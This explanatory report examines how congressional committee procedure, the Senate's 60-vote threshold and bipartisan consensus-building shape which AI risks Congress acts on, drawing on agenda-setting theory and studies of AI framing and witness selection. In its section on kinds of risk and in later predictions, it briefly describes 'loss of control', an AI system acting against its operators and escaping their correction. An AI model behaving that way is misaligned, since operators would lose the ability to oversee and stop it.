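# How Consensus-Building in Congress Decides Which AI Risks Are Taken Up

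## What does it mean for an AI risk to be on the agenda of Congress?

The agenda of the United States Congress is the set of problems its members are giving formal attention to at a given time. It may differ from what worries the public or specialists. Members learn about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through committee hearings, invited forums and bipartisan working groups. They hear about far more risks than they have time to act on, so someone has to choose among them.

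Intimate deepfakes are an AI risk that Congress has acted on. On April 28, 2025, it passed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which makes it a federal crime, in certain circumstances, to publish intimate images of people without their consent. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the ban covers deepfakes, which are digital forgeries that look real. Websites and apps that the law covers must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a complaint, and the FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, enforces this requirement. The House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2 (TIME, 2025).

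The other risk is that AI systems become good enough at hacking, deception or weapons design to cause mass harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists. Those who rated this risk put the chance of it causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% on average, assuming no new precautions. Congress has passed no comparable law about it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) counts three serious bills on the most advanced models, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The only one with a Republican sponsor was still a discussion draft.

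A ban on publishing a certain kind of image is much easier to write than a licensing system for a technology that changes every few months, and nobody asked the 272 specialists what Congress should legislate on first. The contrast is therefore not enough to conclude that Congress has its priorities in the wrong order. But it is large enough to need explaining, and the explanation starts with procedure.

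### Committees, votes and the number 60

*Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes the usual route for a bill. Any member can introduce one, and the chamber then normally sends it to the committee that covers its subject. Most bills stop there because each committee receives far more than it can examine. The committee's chair, who always comes from the majority party, decides which bills and issues the committee formally considers.

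The leader of the minority party on a committee is called the ranking member. Chairs often work closely with their ranking members, but the minority has few ways to make a committee take up a subject. Its members can question witnesses, propose amendments and vote. Since committee seats roughly follow the party balance of the chamber, the minority loses any vote that splits on party lines. A chair who doesn't want to discuss a subject can usually decline to schedule it, and can also keep out particular witnesses or wording.

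News reports tend to blur three different events:

- At a **hearing**, witnesses speak briefly, submit longer written statements and answer questions. The committee decides nothing.
- At a **markup**, members go through the text of a bill, vote on amendments, and then vote on whether to report it, which means sending it to the full chamber with a recommendation. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win.
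- At a **floor vote**, the full House or Senate passes or rejects the bill. Many reported bills never get one.

A hearing doesn't guarantee that a bill will become law, and a bill can become law without one.

In the House, the majority party's leaders largely control which bills reach the floor. They bring up most bills under "suspension of the rules", a faster procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. Neither party holds two-thirds of the House, so most bills that get a vote there need support from both parties to pass.

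Bringing a bill to a vote is harder in the Senate. On most questions, Senate rules set no limit on debate, so senators who oppose a bill can keep it from ever coming to a vote, a tactic called the filibuster. To end a filibuster, at least 16 senators sign a "cloture" motion, and the Senate votes on it two days of session later. Cloture usually takes 60 of the 100 senators. After that, the Senate can consider the bill for at most 30 more hours before a final vote, which needs only a simple majority. Supporters may need 60 votes twice, once to take up the bill and again to end debate on it. The Senate can skip these steps by unanimous consent, but any one senator can block that by objecting.

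Neither party has held 60 Senate seats since early 2010, so anyone who wants a law on AI has a strong reason to seek consensus. Consensus-building here means any procedure that seeks a text or a list of priorities that members of both parties will sign.

Members of Congress can get around the shortage of votes and floor time by attaching a measure to a must-pass bill, one that Congress enacts nearly every year. The standard example is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy. Fiscal year 2025 was the 64th in a row for which Congress enacted one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Because the act passes so dependably, members often use it to carry legislation that belongs to other committees, and some have tried to add AI measures. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt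 that September to attach an exemption from competition law. However, the negotiators who merge the House and Senate versions can drop a provision that one chamber has already passed, and they list the dropped provisions in the explanatory statement they publish.

A bipartisan working group is outside the committee system. Hundreds of informal groups, such as caucuses, working groups and task forces, typically exist in each session (Congressional Research Service, *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups*, 2023). Members can set one up on any subject, invite whom they like and publish their conclusions, but the group can't report a bill. Only a full committee can do that, not a subcommittee. The four senators who ran the closed Insight Forums on AI in 2023 could recommend anything they agreed on, but their recommendations would normally have to go through the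 committees and their chairs to become law.

### Five stages of attention

"On the agenda" can thus mean anything from a passing question to a statute. It helps to separate five stages.

1. **Mentioned.** A member or a witness brings up the risk on an occasion devoted to something else, or to AI in general.
2. **Examined in a session of its own.** A committee or working group gives a whole meeting to it.
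3. **Given a recommendation.** A committee or a group of members asks, in a published document, for action on it.
4. **Given a bill.** A member introduces legislation that addresses it.
5. **Enacted.** A provision about it becomes law, alone or inside a larger bill.

The stages are a measuring stick and not a staircase, since a risk can get a bill without ever having had a hearing.

Mentions in hearings are the easiest sign of congressional attention to count, but also the easiest to misread. *Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban, Park and You, counts the hearings that contained the word "coronavirus". There were two in 2019, five in January 2020, 39 in February, and more than fifty in the first two weeks of March. The two in 2019 almost certainly weren't about COVID-19, because the first reports of the outbreak came out of China on the last day of that year. The 39 in February don't necessarily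 mean that Congress was on high alert. At a hearing on the disease on March 3, the chair of the Senate's health committee, Lamar Alexander, said he believed most people in the country were at low risk. The count did rise before Congress acted, so it has some value, but it gives one stray question the same weight as a full morning with four health officials, and it doesn't distinguish alarm from reassurance.

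The same caution applies to AI. The AI Index (2021), Stanford University's yearly statistical survey of AI, found that mentions of AI in the congressional record more than tripled between the Congress of 2017–2018 and the next one. This shows that members were talking about AI, but not which risks they had in mind, or whether they were thinking of risks.

Mentioning an AI risk differs in kind as well as in weight from making a recommendation about it, and *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) contains examples of both. It quotes an American policymaker who says that thoughtful people, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, fear the end of humanity, and adds, "I don't think we can afford to ignore that". This remark doesn't commit anyone to action. The paper also quotes a passage on artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most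 intellectual work) from the four senators' 2024 policy document. The passage mostly recommends further study, calling for an analysis of how likely such AI is and how large its risks would be, and for a policy framework based on the findings.

Introducing a bill is often not a great step further, because it takes only one willing member. How far the bill has moved since then matters more. *Congress wrestles with AI development* (Bullis, 2026) reported in September 2026 that members of the two chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. The FRONTIER Act, one of the three bills on advanced models, already existed in August 2026, when *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) described a Democratic congressman, Suhas Subramanyam, pressing for a markup the following month. By December its Democratic sponsor, Lori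 Trahan, had released a revised version, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had co-led the original, had not formally joined it. The risk remained at stage four throughout this period.

### Three kinds of risk

A **catastrophic risk** is a possible event that would cause very large harm. People usually judge such an event unlikely in any one year, and it often has no precedent. One AI example is a terrorist group using a model to help build a biological weapon. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it.

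A **diffuse spillover** is a harm to people outside a transaction, spread so widely that each of them bears little of it. A data center benefits its operator and customers, while the carbon from its power supply affects everyone. Similarly, each piece of synthetic text or video costs its maker almost nothing but makes it slightly harder to know what is true.

Comparing these two requires another kind, **harm to identifiable victims**, where particular people are seriously injured and can come forward to describe it. Intimate deepfakes are an example. TIME traced the TAKE IT DOWN Act to campaigning by teenage victims, and Senator Ted Cruz, who led the bill in the Senate, credited survivors who had told their stories.

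The same technology can fall into any of these kinds, depending on how someone describes it. A forged nude picture of a schoolgirl harms an identifiable victim. Widespread forged news clips that make voters doubt even real recordings are a diffuse spillover. A forged video of a president announcing a nuclear strike, released during a crisis, is a catastrophic risk. The 2025 law covers only the intimate images.

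Job loss is just as hard to classify. When a company replaces the staff of one call center with software, the people it lays off can be identified, and their representative in Congress may take their calls. A slow decline in the pay and quality of office work across the country is a spillover that few people could trace to any particular AI system. A sudden collapse in employment, too fast for the economy to absorb, would count as a catastrophe. By choosing one of these descriptions, a member of Congress also narrows the choice of remedy, and perhaps of committee.

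### What specialists worry about

The survey by Saeri and colleagues provides a baseline for comparison with Congress's choices. It is a Delphi study, in which researchers put the same questions to a panel in several rounds. Between rounds, panelists see one another's answers and reasons without names, so that they can revise their views without deferring to the most eminent member. The three rounds took place from September to November 2025. The panel came from 37 countries, and 214 of its 272 members completed every round. They considered 24 risks, which Peter Slattery, a co-author of the survey, and colleagues had distilled from 74 earlier classifications.

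For the risks within their expertise, panelists spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. "Catastrophic" refers to the size of the harm, so slow, widespread harms can qualify. The estimated chance for inequality and unemployment was still 11% in a scenario where governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

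There are reasons to doubt the probabilities. The panelists were specialists in AI risk with no tested record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, although for far more severe outcomes (800 million deaths, in one case). Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems. The figures are more useful for comparing risks than for judging how likely each one is.

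A simpler question avoids some of this. Every panelist, whatever their expertise, chose the three risks that concerned them most for the next five years:

| Risk | Share of panelists choosing it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Intimate deepfakes fall under "fraud and scams" in this scheme, a broad category that did not make the top five. The top five does include loss of consensus reality, the erosion of a shared sense of what is true. That harm is very diffuse, so the list is not limited to sudden disasters.

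The percentages are also low. Had the panelists picked at random, each risk would have drawn 12.5%. The most-chosen risk drew only about twice that, and nearly three in four panelists left it off their lists. Saeri and colleagues describe the result as "dispersion rather than consensus". The ranking also changes with the question. Overreliance on AI came eighth among top concerns and twentieth by severity. The panel agreed much more on who should act, giving governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI high responsibility for nearly every risk. A member of Congress who asked these specialists where to begin would have heard at least five answers, none supported by much more than a quarter of the panel.

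## Why might a search for agreement leave some risks out?

A bipartisan group that began with the specialists' 24 risks would have to drop most of them, because few people would read or sign a document with 24 priorities. Some of that cutting is ordinary editing, but it matters more if the process repeatedly removes certain kinds of risk regardless of the evidence for them. Political scientists have offered several reasons to expect this, and one good reason to think it may do little harm, though most of them were writing about other subjects, such as taxes, town schools and nuclear power.

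### Keeping a subject from being decided

Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, argued that modern societies contain billions of potential conflicts and that democracies survive by stopping nearly all of them at the source. A very effective way to stop a conflict is to deny it an arena, such as a vote, a committee or an agency with the power to act. He thought legislative procedure was full of such devices, and wrote that "organization is the mobilization of bias". Any set of rules makes some disputes easy to pursue and others hard, even if nobody designed the rules with those disputes in mind.

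Schattschneider thought the greatest power lies in defining the alternatives. If a group of senators meets to decide how much to spend on AI research, a witness who wants to talk about licensing the largest models is off the subject. Schattschneider also thought that a strong conflict overwhelms weaker ones, because people who disagree about the weaker ones have to stand together in the strong one. The worst danger to a cause is often a bigger, unrelated fight that takes away its supporters. A Republican and a Democrat who agree about AI risk can stop working together because of a budget fight or an election, even if neither changes their mind about AI.

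Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, applied Schattschneider's phrase to cases where nothing visible happens. In what they call nondecision-making, the prevailing values, rules and power relations keep a grievance from ever becoming an issue that calls for a decision. A committee that votes down a bill or votes to postpone it has made a decision, whereas in a nondecision the subject never comes to a vote.

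Vidich and Bensman studied a small town they called Springdale, which by tradition settled all its business by unanimous vote. The school administrators had serious grievances, but they knew that the town's values were rural and that few of its leaders were professionals, so they kept quiet and nobody had to turn them down. In Congress, a staff member might similarly leave the risk of losing control of AI out of a first draft because she knows that one senator's office will object. Readers of the finished document would not know that anyone had considered it.

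This makes the theory hard to test, since a researcher can't observe an event that didn't happen. Bachrach and Baratz replied that a researcher can still observe the unspoken grievance and the rules that discourage people from raising it. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a critique of their work, argues that they confused subjects that someone covertly suppresses with subjects that drop out because of a general bias. If a chair deliberately buries an AI risk or a group never thinks of it, the risk goes unmentioned either way, but only the chair has done something a journalist could expose. Comparing what experts and witnesses raised with what a group published can show that a subject disappeared, but usually not whether someone suppressed it.

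### How many people have to agree

In a committee vote, the majority can outvote a member who dislikes a sentence, but when everyone has to sign, any signatory can keep out a witness, a subject or a sentence.

The arithmetic is harsh, as an illustration with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each gatekeeper accepts a certain sentence with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that *n* gatekeepers all accept it is 0.8 multiplied by itself *n* times. A vaguer sentence, which each of them accepts with probability 0.99, does much better:

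| Gatekeepers | Precise sentence (0.8 each) | Vaguer sentence (0.99 each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 99% |
| 4 | 41% | 96% |
| 24 | 0.5% | 79% |

If every member of a group must accept a precise sentence, and each does so independently with probability 0.8, a group of four, the number of senators behind the Insight Forums, would keep about 41 of every 100 such sentences. A task force of 24 would keep about one in 200. To match the four senators, each task force member would have to accept a sentence with probability 0.96. Someone who needs to finish a document therefore has good reason to replace a requirement for independent tests with a call to explore approaches to testing, which keeps the subject but drops the commitment.

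The weakest assumption here is that members judge independently. Members of the same party share leaders, donors and sources of advice, so they tend to hold similar views. If all 24 always agreed, the precise sentence would survive 80% of the time, as it would with one person. If two parties each decided as a bloc, independently of each other, it would survive 64% of the time. Even if the two parties never rejected the same sentence, it would survive 60% of the time. The loss depends on how many separate judgments a sentence has to pass, and 24 people may make only two or three.

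Correlation can also come from differences between the sentences themselves. Suppose half are uncontroversial, with an acceptance rate of 0.99, and half are contentious, with a rate of 0.61. The average is still 0.8, but about 39% of the sentences now survive 24 gatekeepers instead of 0.5%. The group gets its document, but almost none of the contentious sentences are in it.

Real groups also bargain. One member can accept a colleague's sentence in return for getting one of her own included. This helps any subject that a member cares enough about to trade for, but it doesn't help a risk that no member champions.

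### Problems that arrive without a solution

A recommendation has to recommend something. John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in health and transport for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), and he concluded that problems and solutions develop largely apart from each other. He described three "streams":

- In the **problem stream**, people come to see some condition as a problem. The cause may be a statistic, experience with an existing program or a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible harm that draws attention to a problem specialists already knew about.
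- In the **policy stream**, specialists develop proposals, often for years. The ones that last are technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to people in the field.
- The **political stream** consists of the public mood, election results and pressure from organized interests.

An issue is most likely to be taken up when someone joins the three streams during a brief "policy window", such as just after an election or a disaster. Kingdon called people who do this "policy entrepreneurs". If nobody has a worked-out proposal when the window opens, the opportunity usually passes.

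Campaigners against intimate deepfakes could base their proposal on copyright law, which already made websites take down material after a complaint. People worried about losing control of AI have no comparable proposal. They can ask for tests, but no test can yet show whether an advanced system would stay under control.

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applied Kingdon's framework to 63 strategic documents on AI that the federal government published from 2016 to 2020. Ethical language was common in them, but often without a specific policy attached. Privacy fared better than fairness, inequality or human rights, perhaps because engineers could offer technical fixes for it. Some ethical aims remained because they served economic ones, as when a document recommended trustworthy AI because it would increase consumer adoption. The documents came from the executive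 branch and predate the current generation of AI, so they are at most indirect evidence about bipartisan groups in Congress.

Congress's attention is also limited. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained why most policies barely change for years and then change abruptly. Congress leaves most subjects to specialized committees and agencies, which can work on hundreds at once, while its leaders can deal with only a few at a time. Each subject comes to be described in a particular way, called its frame, which implies what the problem is and who should deal with it. It also acquires a venue, the committee, chamber, agency or level of government that handles it. People who are losing under this arrangement look for a new frame or a friendlier venue, and finding one makes it easier to find the other, as it did for critics of nuclear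 power.

Baumgartner, in *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective*, credits Schattschneider, Bachrach and Baratz with drawing attention to the issues that never reach the agenda. His work with Jones suggests that such issues can reach the agenda if they are reframed and taken to a different venue. Carbon emissions from data centers, for example, might make no progress as an AI problem but succeed before a different committee as a question about electricity bills. An informal group can choose how to frame an issue, but to get a law it still has to pass the issue to a formal body with its own way of working.

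### Who gains, who pays and who notices

Even a well-designed proposal needs people to push for it, and Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why they may not come forward. If everyone in a group will benefit whether or not they helped, each has a reason to leave the work to others. Small groups can often overcome this because one member may have enough at stake to act alone, and because everyone can see who isn't contributing. Large groups usually have to offer members something extra, such as insurance or professional services.

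In a second example, again with invented figures, an AI product does $10 of harm to each of 300 million people, or $3 billion in total. A rule that would prevent the harm would cost three firms $500 million each, or $1.5 billion in total, which is half the value of its benefits. Yet each firm has 50 million times as much at stake as each citizen. A campaign that lowered the rule's chances by one percentage point would be worth up to $5 million to a single firm. Raising its chances by the same amount would be worth 10 cents to a citizen, which is less than the value of the time it takes to learn that the rule exists. The firms can also agree on a strategy easily because there are only three of them.

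This is the position of most people who suffer a diffuse spillover. But taken alone, the calculation proves too much, since it would rule out most of the consumer and environmental laws that Congress has passed. James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), dealt with this by asking who bears the costs of a policy as well as who enjoys the benefits:

| | A few people bear the costs | Many people share the costs |
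|---|---|---|
| **A few people benefit** | Interest-group politics: organized sides fight or bargain | Client politics: the beneficiaries organize and hardly anyone objects |
| **Many people benefit** | Entrepreneurial politics: someone has to rouse the public | Majoritarian politics: it depends on whether most people think the policy worthwhile |

The $10 harm falls under entrepreneurial politics. The rule can pass, but only if a politician, an activist or a journalist does the work that 300 million people each have no reason to do. Public money for AI research is closer to client politics. Universities and companies want it, each taxpayer pays very little, and few gatekeepers have a reason to remove it. Wilson's scheme therefore suggests that a consensus document will contain plenty of spending and few duties on particular firms, even if everyone who wrote it cares about the harms.

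R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators listen to people who are already organized, but also worry about what inattentive voters might think if an election opponent or a journalist stirred them up. Voters can punish a member only if they notice an effect, can connect it to something the government did, and can see what their own representative contributed. Arnold called this traceability. He added that people notice a harm more readily when its victims live close together, so 2,000 layoffs in one town matter more to a member than the same number scattered across the country.

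A harm is easier to trace to a member's vote when its victims can tell their own story. A parent whose daughter was the target of a forged nude image can explain the harm in a minute and ask a member how he voted. Someone who finds it slightly harder to know what is true can't blame any particular vote. A member is safest from blame when there was no vote, because almost nobody outside Congress will learn that a sentence about some risk was in the second draft of a report and missing from the third.

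The same logic can help a neglected cause. Arnold noted that leaders sometimes weaken traceability on purpose, for example by folding an unpopular measure into a large bill so that nobody has to vote on it separately. A must-pass bill can therefore include a protection that benefits everyone slightly but greatly angers a few firms, or an exemption for those firms.

### Disasters without witnesses

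The people in the $10 example could at least find out about their loss, but a catastrophic risk may harm nobody until the disaster happens. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener called this problem *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), after the "tragedy of the commons", in which people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery. Communities can learn to manage a fishery because they see the catch fall year after year, but with a rare catastrophe they may get no such lessons, or get one too late.

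Wiener gave several reasons for neglect. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall an example, and an unprecedented event has none to recall. Their concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a million deaths don't feel a thousand times worse than a thousand. And the threat of being sued or voted out is a weak deterrent if the disaster would destroy the courts or the electorate.

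Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any given decade. In 99 decades out of 100, there is no disaster and so no victim to testify. A senator who serves for 30 years has about a 97% chance of retiring without seeing one. She will almost certainly face no consequences for blocking a safeguard, and if she passes one, she can't point to anyone it saved, because there would probably have been no disaster anyway. Meanwhile, the firms that have to follow the safeguard can testify about its cost every year.

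A decade without a disaster is also much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If someone thinks the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 1% per decade or zero, a quiet decade should lower her estimate that the risk is real only from 50% to about 49.7%. In politics, though, ten quiet years can look like proof that the people who warned of the risk were wrong.

The illustration leaves out near misses, smaller accidents, laboratory tests and war games, which can make the problem easier by giving a committee something to examine before a disaster. The risk from a new technology is also unlikely to stay at a constant 1%. Wiener didn't recommend acting on every alarming scenario, because precautions against one catastrophe can make another more likely.

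### The case for leaving things out

Keith Krehbiel's *Information and Legislative Organization* (1991) gives a reason to think that leaving a risk out isn't always a loss. Legislators know what outcomes they want, he argued, but often don't know what a bill would do. Finding out takes work, and a chamber has to reward the members who do it. So it gives committees some influence over the result in exchange for expertise, for example by limiting amendments to their bills. It has little reason to fill a committee with enthusiasts, because other members couldn't trust their reports. The rest of the chamber learns more when members who usually disagree reach agreement.

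A good argument for bipartisan groups is that when a senator who fears regulation and one who fears the industry both accept a claim about AI, their agreement is some evidence that it is sound. A gatekeeper who strikes out a risk supported by two anecdotes and an unchecked model may also be helping the other members, because a false alarm uses up limited floor time.

Krehbiel's account depends on legislators changing their positions when they learn something. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, pointed out that theories of committees and lobbying assume this, although researchers had little direct evidence for it. He tested the assumption in a state legislature while working for one of its caucuses. In an interview, the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he explained that he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and briefed about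 75 legislators, each on four bills chosen at random. Because the bills were assigned at random, he could attribute any difference in support to the briefings. The research supports Krehbiel's premise, though a briefing on a pending bill is an easier case than a warning about a technology whose effects specialists dispute.

Krehbiel's view differs from the others on whether omissions follow the evidence. His account holds if groups drop the risks that specialists themselves doubt, but not if they drop risks that specialists rate highly whenever a remedy would cost an organized industry money. This will be hard to settle for AI, because the panel surveyed by Saeri and colleagues agreed far more on who was responsible than on which risk ranked first.

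His account is an awkward defense of silence, because it implies that a legislature that wants to learn shouldn't ignore a risk that is badly understood and potentially enormous. Such a legislature should ask for studies, hearings and reports from companies. The four senators' call for an analysis of the risks of artificial general intelligence is one such request, but it is also vague enough for everyone to sign.

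### Two studies of attention to AI

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested parts of this on AI by asking whether members of Congress follow the public when they talk about it, and whether that depends on how AI is framed. He collected 4,895,518 tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used lists of keywords to record whether each presented AI in terms of innovation (growth and productivity), ethics (bias, rights, safety and similar concerns) or competition (mainly with China). A tweet or article could fit more than one frame.

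He then used time-series models, which estimate whether changes in one series help to predict changes in another. One set of models looked at the public and Congress within the same week. The other included the press as well and allowed for delays of up to two weeks. In the same-week models, a rise of one standard deviation in public tweeting went with these changes in congressional tweeting:

| Frame | Increase in congressional tweets | Chance of a result this strong if there were no link (p-value) |
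|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The influence ran mostly from the public to Congress. A similar rise in congressional tweeting was associated with only 2.4% more public tweets, and the models with delays gave broadly similar results. Schiff concluded that public attention leads congressional attention to AI overall and to its economic side, but has no special role in raising ethical concerns. This goes against the hope that the public would speak up for the social risks while experts handled the rest.

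The evidence is stronger for the first half of this conclusion than for the second. The estimate for ethics is 13.1%, which isn't tiny, and the data are too sparse to distinguish it from either zero or the 20.2% for innovation. People who use the hashtag #AI aren't representative of voters, and Schiff suspected they were unusually interested in innovation. Ethics also grew from almost none of members' AI tweets to about half in three years, without much public prompting. None of the frames isolates catastrophic risk, and a tweet is at most a mention, the weakest of the five stages of attention.

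The other study uses an experiment to test causes. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office received one of six versions at random. An email contained a story, expert information or, as a control, basic background on the think tank, and it presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. Schiff and Schiff then counted link clicks, webinar sign-ups and webinar attendance.

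Emails with expert information raised offices' engagement by 28% over the control, and emails with stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff judged the two equally effective. In their summary for the London School of Economics, they describe one story about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software, and another about rivalry with China. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about competition with both parties. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more responsive.

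The experiment is good evidence that one story about one man can compete with a fact sheet, but weaker evidence about what legislators do next. A click takes little effort, staff members may have done much of the clicking, and the emails went out in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. State legislators also didn't need anyone's agreement to open a link. Most of the theories above suggest that risks are dropped later, when several people with different interests have to accept the same text or when somebody has to pay for the remedy. An ethical concern could interest every office equally and still be dropped at that stage.

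### What the record should look like

Each account implies something about how Congress has handled AI since 2023, and each could turn out to be wrong:

1. If the arithmetic of signatures matters, larger and more divided groups should write vaguer sentences about contested risks. A group of 24 that made firmer commitments than the four senators would count against this.
2. If Bachrach and Baratz are right, some risks that witnesses or specialists stress should be missing from the published documents, with no vote or stated reason.
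3. On Kingdon's account, risks with a ready remedy should reach enactment, while risks without one should get calls for further study.
4. Following Olson, Wilson and Arnold, harm to identifiable victims should get further than diffuse spillovers. Spillovers should advance mainly when a committed politician adopts them, or when the remedy is cheap for organized firms.
5. Wiener's argument implies that members will mention catastrophic risks freely but seldom legislate on them before something visible goes wrong.
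6. If Krehbiel is right, the omitted risks should be those that specialists doubt, and requests for study should lead to actual studies and then to decisions.

One could also argue nearly the opposite of the fifth prediction, that legislation on catastrophic risk might pass easily because neither party is identified with the subject. Voters associate some subjects with one party, such as consumer protection with Democrats, and members of Congress tend to take sides accordingly. Neither party has a traditional position on whether an AI system might escape its operators' control, and neither has voters who want that to happen.

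Evidence from the states supports the general mechanism. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states and examined the passage of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. From 2019 to 2022, AI policy, including some regulation, had broad support in both parties. Jacobson and colleagues attribute this to the issue being new. It had no settled definition, coalition or institutional home, so advocates could steer it toward areas where the parties weren't already fighting. Cooperation became harder as AI became tied to subjects associated with one party, as lobbyists coordinated, and as mild measures gave way to stricter ones.

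The study covered only laws that had passed, which makes agreement look easier than it was, and only about 2% of the legislators contacted answered the survey. The laws also concerned particular uses of AI rather than catastrophes. Still, the study's account makes the rival prediction specific. Catastrophic risks should enter bipartisan documents early and with little dilution, and should run into trouble only when someone proposes a strict remedy or one party makes the issue its own. If these risks are instead dropped or described vaguely while they are still new and before anyone has proposed anything burdensome, then the lack of party ownership isn't enough to keep them in.

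## Who is invited to testify about AI, and who decides?

Members of Congress can't agree or disagree about an AI risk until someone has described it to them. Witnesses need an invitation to testify at a public hearing, and the committee's chair makes the final decision on who gets one.

### From staff memo to witness table

Committee staff usually start the planning. According to a checklist in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), they write the chair a memo on why the committee should hold a hearing, what the hearing should cover and what should come of it. The memo also suggests witnesses and discusses the politics. If the chair approves, staff work out the witness list with committee leaders, executive branch officials and leading figures on the issue. They approach possible witnesses informally before the chair sends a formal letter.

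Staff often interview candidates beforehand, so the committee has a good idea of what each will say. The Congressional Research Service notes in a companion guide that committees generally try to cover a range of views, but may invite only people who share one. A committee can include a celebrity to attract reporters. It also sets the order of witnesses, so it can have a critic speak right after a company executive and respond to him.

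Under a 1970 law, if most of a committee's minority-party members ask before a hearing ends, the committee must give at least one day to witnesses they choose. They rarely need to ask. Christopher Davis, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, calls the rule a "backstop" in *House Committee Hearings* (2025) because the majority normally negotiates and invites some of the witnesses the minority wants.

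The rule lets the minority add a witness, but only on the hearing's subject. A House committee, which the majority controls, is the sole judge of whether testimony is relevant, and the Congressional Research Service reports that Senate committees can also hold minority witnesses to the announced subject. If a chair announces a hearing on AI in hospitals, the minority can bring a nurse who has watched the software miss a diagnosis, but the chair can refuse to hear a biologist who wants to talk about AI-designed viruses. This is a literal case of Schattschneider's claim that the greatest power lies in defining the alternatives. Members can go around the committees, as the four senators did with their closed Insight Forums and Bernie Sanders did with a private briefing, but then they lose the official record.

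### Sixty years of witness lists

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) classifies the 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 committee hearings from 1960 to 2018 by the kind of organization they came from. Of the witnesses whose affiliation was known, 25% were federal officials and 11% were state and local officials. Membership associations such as veterans' groups made up 9%, corporations 9%, universities and think tanks 8%, trade associations 6%, private citizens speaking for no organization 3%, and labor unions 2%.

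Congressional committees now hear about four-fifths fewer witnesses than at their peaks in the 1970s. The House peaked at 29,665 witnesses in the 1977–1979 Congress and the Senate at 17,027 in the 1973–1975 Congress. Ban and colleagues link the peak to a 1974 reform that added subcommittees and part of the decline to a 1995 reform that reduced their number. They suspect that witness numbers also fell because party leaders took power from committee chairs and members spent more time raising money.

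Over the whole period, the average hearing had about ten witnesses. Recent AI hearings have typically had three to five, and in the House each witness gets about five minutes to speak before questions. With fewer seats, a chair gives up more of the panel by inviting someone with an unusual worry, since one witness takes up a quarter of a panel of four but only a tenth of a panel of ten.

Different kinds of witness also bring different kinds of information. Ban and colleagues searched transcripts of House hearings from 1997 to 2016 for words that tend to appear in factual analysis, such as "estimate", "percent" and "risk". These words made up the largest share of testimony from federal officials and researchers, and the smallest share from private citizens and religious representatives. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, a federal official used about 32 more of them than a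 private citizen. The measure is crude, though it agreed fairly well with the judgments of two assistants who compared 100 passages by hand (a correlation of 0.6). It also leaves out much of what persuades legislators, and the teenagers who campaigned against intimate deepfakes would probably have scored low on it.

A chair can hold a hearing on a particular bill or on a subject with no bill attached. Ban and colleagues compared the two across about 31,000 House hearings, leaving out those on nominations or the oversight of agencies, and adjusted for the committee, the subject and the period. Hearings on a bill had about two more witnesses, from a wider mix of organizations:

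| Kind of witness | Average share of a hearing's witnesses | Change if the hearing was on a bill |
|---|---|---|
| Federal officials | 34.8% | −7.6 points |
| Universities and think tanks | 9.3% | −1.9 points |
| Corporations | 8.1% | −1.6 points |
| Congress itself | 7.7% | +6.2 points |
| Membership associations | 7.8% | +3.1 points |
| Trade associations | 5.7% | +1.9 points |
| Labor unions | 2.2% | +0.6 points |

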